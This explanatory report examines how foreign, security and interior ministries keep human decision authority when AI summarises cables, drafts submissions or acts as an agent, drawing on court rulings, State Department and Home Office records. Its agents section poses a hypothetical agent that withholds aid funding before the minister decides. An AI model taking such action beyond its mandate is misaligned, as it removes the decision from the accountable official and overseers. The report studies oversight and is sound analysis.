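# Keeping Human Decision Authority over AI-Supported Work in Foreign and Security Ministries

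## What does it mean to keep a decision that AI helped prepare?

Governments make most foreign and security decisions on paper. Officials in a foreign, defence, interior or intelligence ministry gather reports, consult experts and lawyers, and write a short recommendation, which a minister or senior official approves or rejects. Officials now give parts of that work to artificial intelligence, chiefly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can summarise reports, assess a situation, draft a text and propose options. The law and the ministries' own policies still leave the decision with people. It is harder to tell whether people really do decide, because a person can sign a paper without having had much to do with its content.

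Decision authority is the legal or constitutional power to make a given decision and the duty to answer for it. No AI system holds this authority. Ministries mostly ask AI for decision support: a summary, assessment, forecast, draft or option that informs a decision without carrying it out. An AI agent can also act in other systems as it carries out a task in several steps, for instance by searching a database, filling in a form and sending it off.

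### From the embassy's report to the minister's signature

In an invented but ordinary case, a foreign ministry pays for a programme that trains police in a partner country. Reports arrive that officers there have beaten detainees, and the minister must decide whether to suspend the funding.

The first reports come from the embassy, whose staff talk to lawyers, journalists and the police and send cables home. A desk officer in the capital reads these alongside the press and the findings of human rights groups. AI can be used even at this early stage, to translate the material and summarize sixty items on one page. If one item identifies the police unit that did the beating and the summary leaves out the unit's name, nobody later in the process will know it is missing.

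Specialists then make a technical assessment, a judgement of fact with a stated level of confidence. In this case, they judge whether officers from the training programme took part. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes levels at which AI could do such work when a government is deciding whether to use force, and these levels fit smaller decisions too. At the lowest level, AI does the job of junior staff, such as spotting vehicles in an image. Higher up, it looks for patterns in movements or communications. At the highest level, it produces likely scenarios, perhaps with recommended courses of action, which is work for senior analysts.

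The legal adviser comes next. This government lawyer says whether a proposed action is lawful, and AI can search for precedents and draft the opinion. But lawyers answer the question they are asked using the facts they are given. Because the unit's name is missing from those facts, the lawyer may advise in good faith that nothing links the programme to the abuse.

Somebody now has to write the submission, the paper on which the minister will decide. American officials at both the State Department and the Pentagon call it an action memo. The Department of War's *Guidance and Templates* include one form for memos that seek a decision and another for memos that only inform. The US State Department's *Action and Clearance Procedures* (2023) make one office responsible for the paper from first draft to final decision. The State Department's memo template gives the drafter four lines for the main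 point and two pages for everything, including the options, their risks and any disagreement among colleagues. Each recommendation ends with a line to approve or disapprove. The minister should have at least five business days, and a bureau that wants an answer sooner needs permission and a compelling reason.

Drafting the minister's two-page brief is a tempting use of a language model, which can do it in seconds. The draft also sets the final form of the options. If it lists only "continue" and "suspend", the minister may never think of keeping the forensic laboratory and dropping the riot squad.

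Other offices clear the paper before it goes to the minister. At the US State Department, the responsible office identifies which offices have a substantial interest, and each of them either marks the paper "ok" or dissents. If the two sides cannot settle a dissent, it goes with the proposal to someone senior to both. The responsible office may proceed without waiting for an office that is slow to reply. In an emergency it may skip normal clearance, but it must take responsibility for doing so and promptly tell the offices it left out. AI could suggest who should clear the paper, merge the comments, or shorten a dissent to fit the page, but a summary such as "some offices noted risks" would largely remove the dissent before it reached the minister.

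The minister reads the memo, or an AI digest of it, and marks a decision. The responsible office turns that decision into instructions for the embassy and the finance department, follows up on them and files the record. An AI agent could do much of the office's work too, including writing the record that people would later use to find out what happened.

Ministers depended on other people's summaries long before AI. In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), the High Court of Australia held that a minister had acted lawfully when he read a 13-page submission and 15 pages of draft reasons but none of the 213 pages behind them. A minister may rely on a summary alone if it is accurate and gives the essential content in full, but omitting a material fact that he must consider can invalidate the decision. The court also quoted a concession from an older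 judgment that a minister who works this way takes his view of a case largely from his officials.

Boughey (2024), in *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making*, points out that this trust rests on the law's assumption that expert, impartial officials write the summaries. An AI summary that no official has compared with the originals does not fit that assumption. Agreement between offices also means less than it used to if they all use the same model, one to summarise the cables, another to draft the memo and a third to check it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, warn that a bureaucracy that relies heavily on AI may lose some of the variety in moral outlook that helps civil servants correct one another.

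### Signing and controlling

A person can keep the right to decide while someone else effectively makes the decision. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she has to know the subject to do it well. Let E be the probability that she has learned enough to choose for herself, and e the probability that he has. When she has, she picks the option she prefers. When only he has, she approves his proposal because anything she chose without that knowledge might be worse. The subordinate therefore decides in (1 − E) × e of cases.

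If a subordinate masters nine files in ten (e = 0.9), a superior who masters four in five leaves him effectively making 18 per cent of the decisions. If she masters only one in five, his share rises to 72 per cent, though her formal powers are unchanged. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift control downward in this way. In their model the subordinate has his own interests, and how much the superior loses depends on how closely they match hers. The point applies even to an AI system with no interests of its own, because a superior who has not mastered the file can still approve a proposal that is slightly wrong or answers a slightly different question.

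A minister has formal authority when the law or procedure requires their approval. Effective control means being able to understand, question, change or refuse a proposal, with enough time and information to do so.

On the evening of 14 December 2016, an Australian immigration minister had formal authority but very little control. The Federal Court of Australia reconstructed the evening almost minute by minute in *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017). At 4:15 pm, a court had set aside his earlier decisions to cancel two men's visas and ordered their immediate release from detention. His department had expected to lose and wanted new decisions before the men were released. The statute required the minister to make those decisions personally.

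In a case that involved no AI, a minister cancelled two men's visas in one evening. The files reached his office by email at 7:37 and 7:43 pm, about 370 pages on one man and 330 on the other. An official had told colleagues earlier that day not to show the minister drafts or discuss them with him. He cancelled one visa at 8:18 and the other at 8:25. Each file contained a draft statement of reasons for cancelling, and he signed both without alteration, though a member of his staff caught some typing errors. The judges allowed a few minutes for printing and calculated that he had at most 43 minutes for both men, too little for the "active intellectual process" that the law required. He had signed a statement in each case that he had considered all the information before him. The judges said he may have believed this, but his belief did not settle the matter. They set both decisions aside.

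The ruling did not set a minimum reading time. The Federal Court of Australia later dismissed a challenge to a minister who had spent about an hour on one visa, and in 2025 it rejected another complaint about the time a minister had given to a submission. Forty-three minutes can show that a minister could not have considered 700 pages, but having enough time does not show that he considered them.

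### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Much of the writing about AI describes control by where the human stands in relation to the system. The vocabulary draws heavily on the debate about weapons. Bode (2025) explains in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a person in the loop has to authorise the use of force. A person on the loop supervises a system that can find and fire on targets by itself, and may have only a short time to veto. When humans are off the loop, the system acts without their involvement. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) give civilian versions of these terms, which they trace to European Union guidelines of 2019. They also include human-in-command, for people who keep ultimate authority over a system and its objectives.

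In a ministry, an official who approves every AI-drafted letter is in the loop. An official who watches a system sort incoming cables, and steps in when it misfiles something, is on the loop. The senior official who rules that AI may not be used on asylum files is in command.

A person can hold any of these positions without affecting the decision. Bode warns that a human at the tail end may be merely "ornamental", and that talk of loops draws attention away from earlier stages, such as the preparation of data. In the police-training case, an inspector who asked only whether a human was in the loop would be satisfied by the minister's mark on the memo and would not catch the missing name.

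The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, gives more reasons why reviewers may not overrule a system in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). They may fear the consequences of rejecting a recommendation that later proves right, feel unqualified to challenge a system's recommendation when it draws on specialised data, or lack the power to intervene. For example, when the English exams regulator used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

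The EDPS also cites the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say and frequently followed the tool. The briefing treats this as a classic case of automation bias, which is following automated advice when it is wrong or without checking it. That conclusion seems hasty, since officers who agreed with the tool because it was right would have the same record as officers who had stopped thinking. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject automated advice that is right.

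Counting overrides, the human decisions that depart from what the AI recommended, doesn't help much either. A high count could come from alert officials or from officials who distrust the machine on principle, and only an experiment or a later check against the facts can show which. The briefing's practical advice still holds, though. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, their organisation should supervise the system as if it were deciding alone.

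### Law, fact, preference and machine output

A minister seldom has a single recommendation to accept or refuse. On 2 September 2024 Britain's Business Secretary suspended export licences for military equipment to Israel after an adverse assessment by the Foreign Secretary, but exempted F-35 fighter parts that go into an international pool of spares (Court of Appeal, 2025). Policy experts in the Foreign Office had been assessing Israel's compliance with the laws of war since November 2023, using press and charity reports and the government's own contacts with Israeli officials. The Defence Secretary advised on how a halt would affect the F-35 programme.

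According to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*, the government argued that withdrawing from the fighter jet programme would damage national security and undermine American confidence in Britain and NATO. The judges who first heard the case accepted that the parts could contribute to breaches of humanitarian law, but left the choice to ministers, who answer to parliament. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused the Palestinian group Al-Haq permission to appeal.

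The inputs to such a decision differ in kind, so a minister cannot just add them up. Law limits what the minister may do. Lawyers can be unsure or disagree, but the minister cannot replace their answer with a preferred one. A technical assessment describes the facts and gives a level of confidence. The minister may doubt it, send it back, or act despite the danger it describes, but this does not change the facts. Political priorities are what the government wants, and intelligence analysis cannot supply them. As Boughey puts it, political considerations are for the minister to add, not for the public service.

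An AI output has no authority of its own, but it can read like legal advice, an assessment or a policy recommendation. A model may write that a measure is lawful, put the chance of a coup at 70 per cent, or recommend the firmer option, which already contains a view of what the government should want. The statement about the law is only a draft until a lawyer has checked it and takes responsibility for it as legal advice. The 70 per cent is likewise a draft until an analyst has checked it and takes responsibility for it as an assessment.

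Schmitz and Bryson defend roughly this position. They argue that responsibility in a democratic bureaucracy has to run through human beings up to elected representatives, and that staff who use an AI system must be able to verify that it works correctly. When responsibility is lost in what they call an "ethics sink", they blame choices in the design of the technology and the institution, and deny that AI makes such sinks inevitable. Bode is less comfortable with a strict hierarchy of people over tools. She argues that the capacity to decide and act comes to be distributed between people and systems as they interact. These views can both be right, because it should be clear who must answer for a decision even if it is unclear who shaped it.

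Any ministry that uses AI in this work therefore has to keep control and be able to show people who were not in the room that it has done so. Keeping control means arranging the work so that the person who signs can still understand, question, change or refuse what they are given, even when the advice conflicts and only hours remain. Showing it requires assurance, which means giving someone other than the system's owner good grounds to believe a claim about the system. Without that, a parliament or a court will have difficulty distinguishing a ministry that kept control from one that lost it. The Australian minister's signed statements did not persuade the judges, who relied instead on the times of the emails.

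## What do foreign and security ministries use AI for today?

Ministries have disclosed AI uses ranging from filling in forms to proposing what a government should do. These uses differ in how close they come to the decision. Clerical work is furthest from it, followed by search and translation, summaries and assessments, drafting advice, and generating options. Action by an AI agent is closest, because an agent can change something in the world before anyone has approved it.

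This order is hard to enforce because a single program can do most of these jobs. Within ten minutes, a diplomat can ask the same chatbot to translate an article, summarise a week of local press and recommend a reply to the host government.

### The State Department's chatbot

The US State Department has an unusually full public record of its AI use. *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) traces the growth of its in-house chatbot, StateChat, from 150 early testers to more than 62,000 users in June 2026, in a department of about 80,000 employees. A federal fund put $18.2 million into the project, and the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* reports adoption at 98 per cent of posts worldwide.

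The documents StateChat can read matter more than the number of people who have it. The State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), a guide for other agencies, describes about a year of work to obtain a high-level security authorisation. This allowed StateChat to draw on cables and internal reports, when staff could otherwise have used it only on material that was not sensitive. Staff still cannot use it on classified papers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). American diplomats produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, far more than any desk officer could read, which helps explain the demand for summaries.

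Between 26 August and 26 September 2025 the department surveyed StateChat's users. About 3,700 employees began the survey and 2,706 gave enough answers to analyse. Ninety per cent of the regular users among them reported saving time, and the average reported saving was 1.6 hours a week for each task. Staff chose whether to take part, which probably drew in enthusiasts. The department said that statistical inference was not appropriate, so the results describe only the people who answered, not all 62,000 users.

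Other official figures are higher and hard to reconcile. The Technology Modernization Fund reports average savings of two hours a week per user, 20,000 hours a week across the top uses, and a projected total of nearly two million hours in 2026. If all 62,000 users saved two hours a week, the weekly total would be 124,000 hours. At 20,000 hours a week, the yearly total would be about one million. Occasional users and tasks outside the top uses may explain some of the differences, but the fund does not show its calculation.

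Even an accurate count of hours saved would be a poor measure of human control. An officer who checks a summary against the original cables saves less time than one who forwards it unread. Some regular users told the department that they had saved no time, partly because they spent time verifying outputs, and they may have been the more careful users. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department* news page, the department has also switched the underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to OpenAI's GPT 4.1 since the survey, so the ratings may not describe the chatbot that staff use now.

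### Clerical work, search and translation

Much of the older use is plain office work. The State Department's *AI Inventory* (2024) lists a bot that enters data into the federal procurement system. In an early generative AI project, the department digitised and translated more than 115,000 documents and extracted key data from them, which helped it track more than $800 million in lease obligations. StateChat now also answers questions using the Foreign Affairs Manual, the department's rulebook. India's external affairs ministry runs an automated portal where citizens in trouble abroad can file and follow complaints. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) cites internal reports that response times improved by more than 25 per cent.

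An error in a lease database will seldom alter foreign policy, but some work that looks clerical, such as declassifying old cables, involves decisions that matter. In slides on a declassification pilot, the State Department (2024) reported that AI had cut the volume for people to review by 80 per cent. Officials who read only the remaining fifth have no chance to notice a mistake in the rest unless someone samples it.

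Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) reports that the State Department planned to use a chatbot, StateChat, to pick the foreign service officers who would sit on its annual selection boards. These boards decide on promotions.

### Summaries and assessments

When ministries use AI for summaries and assessments, it begins to affect what a minister believes. Siddiqui, in *AI Should Assist, Not Replace, U.S. Diplomats*, gives an example from early 2021, when she worked on Iranian threats at the State Department's Global Engagement Center. Her team used AI to map disinformation aimed at Afghanistan and found an 800 per cent surge in coordinated narratives that Iranian, Russian and Chinese actors were amplifying. People could hardly have measured this by hand, she writes, which means that they could hardly have checked the AI's result by hand either.

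Siddiqui, a Foreign Service officer for more than 20 years, would like more of this kind of early warning. She recalls that in 2013 Iraqi and Syrian news outlets were reporting that foreign fighters were flowing into Iraq, while Washington assumed the country was stabilising. AI could have gathered and translated those reports sooner. But her team had already passed warnings to the National Security Council, and in 2021 resistance inside the institution blocked the response her colleagues proposed. In both cases the information existed but the people who could have acted on it did not, so a better summary might not have helped. She also warns that relying heavily on automated systems can weaken analysts' instincts and encourage "passive acceptance of machine outputs".

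Kelsey Atherton, a journalist who covers military technology, told The Foreign Service Journal that AI might lead political officers and defence attachés to believe they have more, and more accurate, information than they do. The authoritative tone of the output makes this worse. He also cited a report that US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, uses Claude for intelligence assessments.

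Crocker, a former commercial diplomat, would bring AI in even earlier, when an officer comes back from a meeting. In *Transforming Diplomatic Productivity with AI*, he proposes an agent that would ask the officer who was there, what they discussed and what should happen next. Software would then grade the officer's reports for originality and for how often later reports cited them. Crocker wants to reward diplomats for cultivating people instead of rewriting the local newspaper, and he expects a full system to take years. The grading seems risky because officers who wanted promotion would learn what the software scored highly, and a dull but important report that nobody cited would count against its author.

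Interior ministries use AI for law enforcement as well as paperwork. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 86 entries in the US Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory that support law enforcement, 36 per cent of the total. Some of these systems inform decisions much more directly than others, so the count doesn't show how many influence what happens to a particular person.

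### Where research ends and advice begins

In April 2026 a member of parliament asked Britain's Foreign Office whether it had used AI to help draft legislation or policy. The junior minister Malhotra (2026) replied in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* that staff routinely used AI for administrative tasks, "subject research" and arranging information into standard templates, but not to draft policy advice or legislation. In a further answer in June, Malhotra said that Microsoft Copilot was the only generative AI tool the department had cleared, and that all staff could use it.

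Requiring officials to write their own recommendations makes sense because an official who only edits a fluent draft may never form her own view. If she writes the recommendation herself, she must at least work out what she thinks, and somebody can later ask her why she thought it.

But policy advice consists largely of research. In the police-training case, the summary that left out the name of the police unit would count as subject research. If an official relied on that summary, the minister would decide without knowing the unit's name, which was the most important fact, even if the official wrote the whole submission herself.

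In *Are AI Consular Officers in Our Future?*, Hopper, a retired consular officer, asked three chatbots whether AI could take over visa decisions. xAI's Grok cited a report of a model that predicted the outcome of visa applications with 90 per cent accuracy. When Hopper asked for the evidence, the study turned out to be an article that a man in Pakistan had published about his own model. An official in more of a hurry might have put the 90 per cent figure into a policy paper in her own words without breaking the rule.

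Standard templates such as submissions also cause problems, because whoever arranges information into them has to choose what counts as a risk and what to leave out. Malhotra (2025), in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, told parliament that the department used AI for translation, document classification and data analysis to support its policy and consular teams. AI output therefore reaches the people who write the advice, even if they write it without using AI themselves.

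Officials using AI can move from research to advice without noticing. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026) describes an American officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major policy speech, synthesise the cable traffic and draft strategic recommendations. The work took an afternoon instead of several days, and it would be hard to say when the research stopped and the advice began.

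The British line can work as a rule about who writes the text, though Malhotra did not say how the department checks this, and checking would be difficult when the assistant is built into the word processor. The line fails as an assurance that AI does not influence policy advice. A member of parliament might learn more by asking which facts in a submission the official knew only from an AI output.

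### Options and faster decisions

There is little public evidence of ministries using AI to develop options. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) lists conflict warning and simulated negotiations among diplomatic uses, but most such uses that ministries themselves describe are prototypes or intentions.

Germany has the best-described prototypes. Each federal ministry has a data lab, where developers can build tools alongside the officials who will use them. Digital Watch's *Networking Session #26 Transforming Diplomacy for a Shared Tomorrow* (2025) records a talk by staff of the Foreign Office's Data Innovation Lab, which was working on three ideas. One was a "virtual embassy" for people who cannot reach a real one. Another was a training program that would put young diplomats in unfamiliar situations and make them find arguments quickly. The third, developed with other ministries and Germany's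 development agency, was a tool to help delegations at the next UN climate conference keep up with more documents than they could read. The lab planned to publish that tool's code, which could help smaller countries.

Claire Patzig, a computer scientist at the lab, explained that such tools are hard to evaluate because diplomacy has no clearly defined goal to measure against. By contrast, a developer can report that a cancer-detection system is right 98 per cent of the time. A ministry could still count how often a negotiation tool misquoted a country's position or missed a relevant document. Scoring a proposed compromise, the output closest to a decision, would be much harder.

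Japan's Defence Ministry wants to use AI to speed up decision-making. According to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), the expected uses in the ministry's Defence AI Vision of 27 November 2026 include analysing radar data and satellite images, cyber defence and logistics. In its earlier policy, the ministry wrote that "human involvement must be ensured". It now writes that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", which the newspaper describes as stronger language.

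It is weaker in one respect, because a person can bear responsibility for something she had no part in. The ministry comes closer to effective control with another of its five principles, which says staff should avoid blindly accepting AI recommendations. Checking recommendations will take up some of the time that AI saves, and the ministry will have to decide which ones to check.

### Agents

In the strategy it released on 30 September 2025, the State Department planned to use AI agents for administrative work, crisis response and the oversight of foreign assistance, MeriTalk reported. "We're going to roll out agentic AI," its chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, said in February 2026. At that point, the department's 2025 inventory did not explicitly list any agents, according to FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*. By July, the plan had grown to include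 systems in which several specialised agents work together on one task, MeriTalk (2026) reported.

Amy Ritualo, the State Department's acting chief data and AI officer, was more cautious in April. In FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026), she said the department was at an "exploration stage" and suggested starting with the paperwork for moving diplomats and their families, who change posts every two or three years. This work involves dozens of computer systems and has to account for schools and pets. She said agents might also stress-test policies, but the department would not let them make foreign policy decisions.

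That exclusion is clear enough for a decision to recognise a government or expel an ambassador, but less clear for the oversight of foreign assistance. Suppose an agent monitors payments to the police-training programme and holds back the next instalment because a report is late. This is formally an administrative step, but the partner government would see that the money had stopped, and the funding would have been suspended before the minister decided whether to suspend it.

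FedScoop reported in May 2026 that an experimental cybersecurity agent at the State Department could sort through the malware on a thumb drive in 25 minutes, a task that takes a person four days. The department had not yet made the agent part of staff work. If a specialist must repeat the whole analysis to verify it, the agent saves no time, so the department will need a faster check, such as repeating a random sample.

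Ritualo wants employees to understand that they are responsible for whatever an agent does for them, and wants the department to be able to monitor what agents decide and why. That monitoring takes staff, and in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture says that his department no longer has the resources to keep a person in the loop. He would instead give agents minimal privileges and monitor the networks continuously. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection disagreed and wanted to keep people in the loop. The State Department has also cut staff, laying off 1,350 employees in a reorganisation, according to Nextgov/FCW. If it hands routine work to agents because it has fewer people, it will also have fewer people to notice the agents' mistakes.

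Training for new American diplomats now includes an "SI module" on which AI tools to use and how not to use them. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that the State Department ordered its staff in October 2026 to use for AI (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*).

### Beyond the public record

Nearly everything above concerns unclassified work. The State Department's 2025 strategy also includes classified AI systems, but readers cannot learn what those systems do from the public descriptions of StateChat. GAO, the congressional auditor, excluded the Pentagon from its review of agencies' AI inventories because the Pentagon is exempt from some of the reporting rules. Ministers often base their most serious decisions on secret intelligence, so the public record is least complete for the decisions where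 human control matters most.

Inventories list systems, so even for work that is not secret, an entry for a chatbot does not show whether staff use it to tidy their grammar or to decide which options a minister sees. It is hard to find any public count of submissions that contain AI-written text, or of summaries that an official checked against the originals.

Ministries may not know everything their staff use AI for. Kruchoski writes that the AI tools diplomats are building and sharing are not for high-stakes use. He also warns that when official tools are slow to arrive, staff find commercial ones and use them on personal devices and consumer accounts. If an official summarises a problem that way and then types up the conclusions at work, the file won't show that AI was involved.

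## Who may lawfully decide, and what do the rules on AI add?

Most of the law on who may lawfully decide is older than AI. Parliaments give powers to named office-holders, and courts have long ruled on how much of the work an office-holder may leave to somebody else. Those rulings apply to a minister who relies on a chatbot's summary, whether or not the file mentions the chatbot. The newer rules on AI are more specific about what human control involves, but most exclude defence, intelligence or national security.

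### Acting in the minister's name

During the Second World War, a British official signed a notice taking over a factory owned by Carltona, a food company. Carltona objected that the people who legally held this power had never considered the matter themselves. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many powers for one person to exercise, so responsible officials must normally exercise them. In law, the official's decision is the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and for any decision to leave an important matter to someone too junior.

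This Carltona principle lets officials take thousands of decisions in the minister's name, though the minister sees only a few of them. It depends on an official who works under the minister and can take responsibility for a judgement, and a language model fits that description badly. In the Social Security Act 1998, the British Parliament expressly allowed computers to decide benefit claims if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. Australia's Migration Act has a similar clause, under which a computer's decision on certain visa matters counts as the minister's. Without such a clause, a ministry would be unwise to assume that software can decide in the minister's name.

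Ministers cannot pass some powers down even to officials. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. Adams was sentenced to prison for trying twice to escape. In *R v Adams* (2020) the UK Supreme Court quashed those convictions because the law had required the Secretary of State to consider the detention personally, and he had not. Parliament legislated in 2023 to validate such orders, but for other powers a court would still have to work out whether the statute requires the minister's own decision. Some statutes are explicit. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a Secretary of State must personally decide to issue an interception warrant. AI could help prepare the application, but neither a program nor an official could take that decision for the minister.

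A minister who decides personally can still act unlawfully by treating the answer as settled in advance. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a ministry had refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and the company had spent some £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that a ministry may have a firm policy as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

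A closer parallel to AI is *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), in which the High Court quashed the housing minister's refusal to let a company dig gravel from farmland. The court reasoned that his policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected had in effect handed that minister the decision. The same reasoning would apply if a ministry told its staff to refuse every visa application that a model marked as high risk. Fettering is much harder to prove where no such instruction exists and officials simply never depart from the model.

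### When a letter is not a decision

An official-looking letter may not record an actual decision, as happened to Mr Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer who owed tax and interest. In December 2014 a tax official typed some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter saying that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. He paid, but the tax office later maintained that it had never agreed to forgo the rest of the interest.

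In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The tax office's letter was an outward act, but the official had not made up his mind to cancel the interest, so there was no decision. Justice Kerr, dissenting, pointed out that automated systems were already challenging the expectation that a human reaches a conclusion before a letter goes out. He also thought it unfair to let an agency tell a citizen that a matter was settled and later deny having decided it.

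The majority's test protects human decision authority in one sense, because it prevents software from committing the government by accident. But the person who believed the letter bears the consequences of the mistake. Suppose an AI agent in a trade ministry emails an exporter that her licence has been granted, when no official has considered the application. On the majority's reasoning, she may have no licence, even though she has already shipped the goods. Kerr had the stronger argument on fairness, since the ministry chose the system and could have required an official to confirm each letter before it was sent.

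### Delegation and war in the United States

American law also lets senior officials delegate. Under section 301 of title 3 of the United States Code, a president may assign statutory functions, in writing, to the head of a department or another Senate-confirmed official. As for department heads' own powers, the federal appeals court in Washington held in *US Telecom Association v FCC* (2004) that an agency may normally delegate to its subordinates, but to outsiders only if Congress has clearly allowed it. A commercial AI model is neither a Senate-confirmed official nor a subordinate officer.

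When an official signs what an AI model proposes, the decision is harder to challenge in America than in Australia. In *Morgan v United States* (1936) the Supreme Court held that whoever decides must have considered the evidence, though assistants may sift and analyse it first. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the court added that judges should not normally question a cabinet member about how he reached his conclusion. Australian courts are more willing to examine this, as when judges used the times of a minister's emails to work out what he had done that evening. An American official who approved an AI draft unread would have broken the 1936 rule, but an outsider would find it hard to prove.

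There is even less law on delegating the decision to start a war. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, wrote a policy brief on this for Erskine's report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, which Australia's defence department funded. Deeks urges senior leaders to give clear instructions on whether domestic law permits them to delegate the use of force to autonomous systems, and under what standards. The question is hardest for defences that must react within seconds, because the real decision may be a standing order that someone approved months earlier.

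Deeks also considers who is responsible when AI contributes to an attack that should not have happened. A developer may have trained the system poorly, an enemy may have corrupted its data, or two countries' systems may have reacted to each other in ways nobody intended. She concludes that an attack resulting from such errors would probably break the international law on when states may use force. The state might escape responsibility if its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or if it had a recognised legal excuse. She calls the law in this area "nascent".

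A state that claimed to have made a reasonable mistake would have to show what it had done beforehand to avoid one. Deeks recommends protecting systems against hacking and poisoned data, and writing contracts that let the defence department see a supplier's data sets, its training process and the limits of its system. A ministry that bought a model without those terms would have trouble explaining why it had trusted the model's warning. She also advises against replacing people with machines unless the machines are more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine error. That accuracy would be very hard to establish for decisions to go to war, because there are few past cases to learn from.

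### The asylum tools in Britain's Home Office

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, has introduced AI into asylum decisions, which are far more common than decisions to go to war but can also lead to someone's death. The caseworker must judge whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, using the applicant's interview and information about the country. The caseworker may never have met the applicant, since a colleague can conduct the interview. The transcript is often the most important document in the file, and it can exceed 50 pages.

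One tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses the transcript. The other, Asylum Policy Search, uses the department's notes on each country to answer questions. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o and write new text, so either can drop a fact or change its meaning. The search tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and the summarisation tool in April 2026.

The department tested both in 2024. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies that reviews took about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved 37 minutes a case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The staff logged their own times, and the department picked the units because they were available.

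Checks on a sample of finished decisions found similar quality with and without each tool. For the summaries, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because technical specialists had read every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore did not test what caseworkers do with a bad summary.

Another figure that critics often repeat, that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, represents about six caseworkers, because only 26 people answered the survey that the department analysed. The 5 per cent who lacked confidence in the search tool were two people out of 39. The interviews were more useful. Some caseworkers said that the summaries saved them little time because they did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot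 technically simple.

### The legal opinion and the reply

In March 2026 the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson argued that aspects of this use were probably unlawful. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants such tools banned, commissioned their opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. A legal opinion is advice to a client, and a court may disagree with it.

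The barristers' argument starts from the duty to take everything material into account, which the courts apply strictly in asylum cases. A caseworker who uses the AI summary and also considers the full transcript and country notes meets that duty. One who relies on the summary in place of the transcript may miss a relevant fact, and the decision may then be unlawful even though a person made it. This is so even if the tool processed the missing fact, because the caseworker must consider it personally. The barristers did not argue that AI was deciding asylum claims. As far as they understood current practice, caseworkers were neither handing over their decisions nor fettering their discretion.

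The barristers suspect that this happens, because they cannot see where the time savings would come from if caseworkers read everything carefully. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since people read a story faster when they already know its outline, and caseworkers told the Home Office that the summaries refreshed their memory of a case. The Home Office could help settle this by publishing how long caseworkers keep transcripts open relative to the length of the transcripts.

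Two further arguments would hold even if every caseworker read every page. The first is that the department had to make adequate inquiries into the tools' accuracy, their biases and the alternatives before adopting them. Lawyers call this the *Tameside* duty, after a 1976 case. The second is that fairness requires the department to tell applicants about the AI and show them the summaries, since an applicant is well placed to notice if a summary gives the wrong prison or year.

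The Home Office first answered that "AI will not decide asylum claims", as The Independent's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* (2026) reported, but the barristers had not claimed that it would. In *Asylum*, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), gave parliament a better answer on 28 April, stating that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding, and that the department's quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted. If caseworkers obey that rule, much of the legal risk is removed. The rule also makes the lack of source references harder to defend, because references would help caseworkers follow it.

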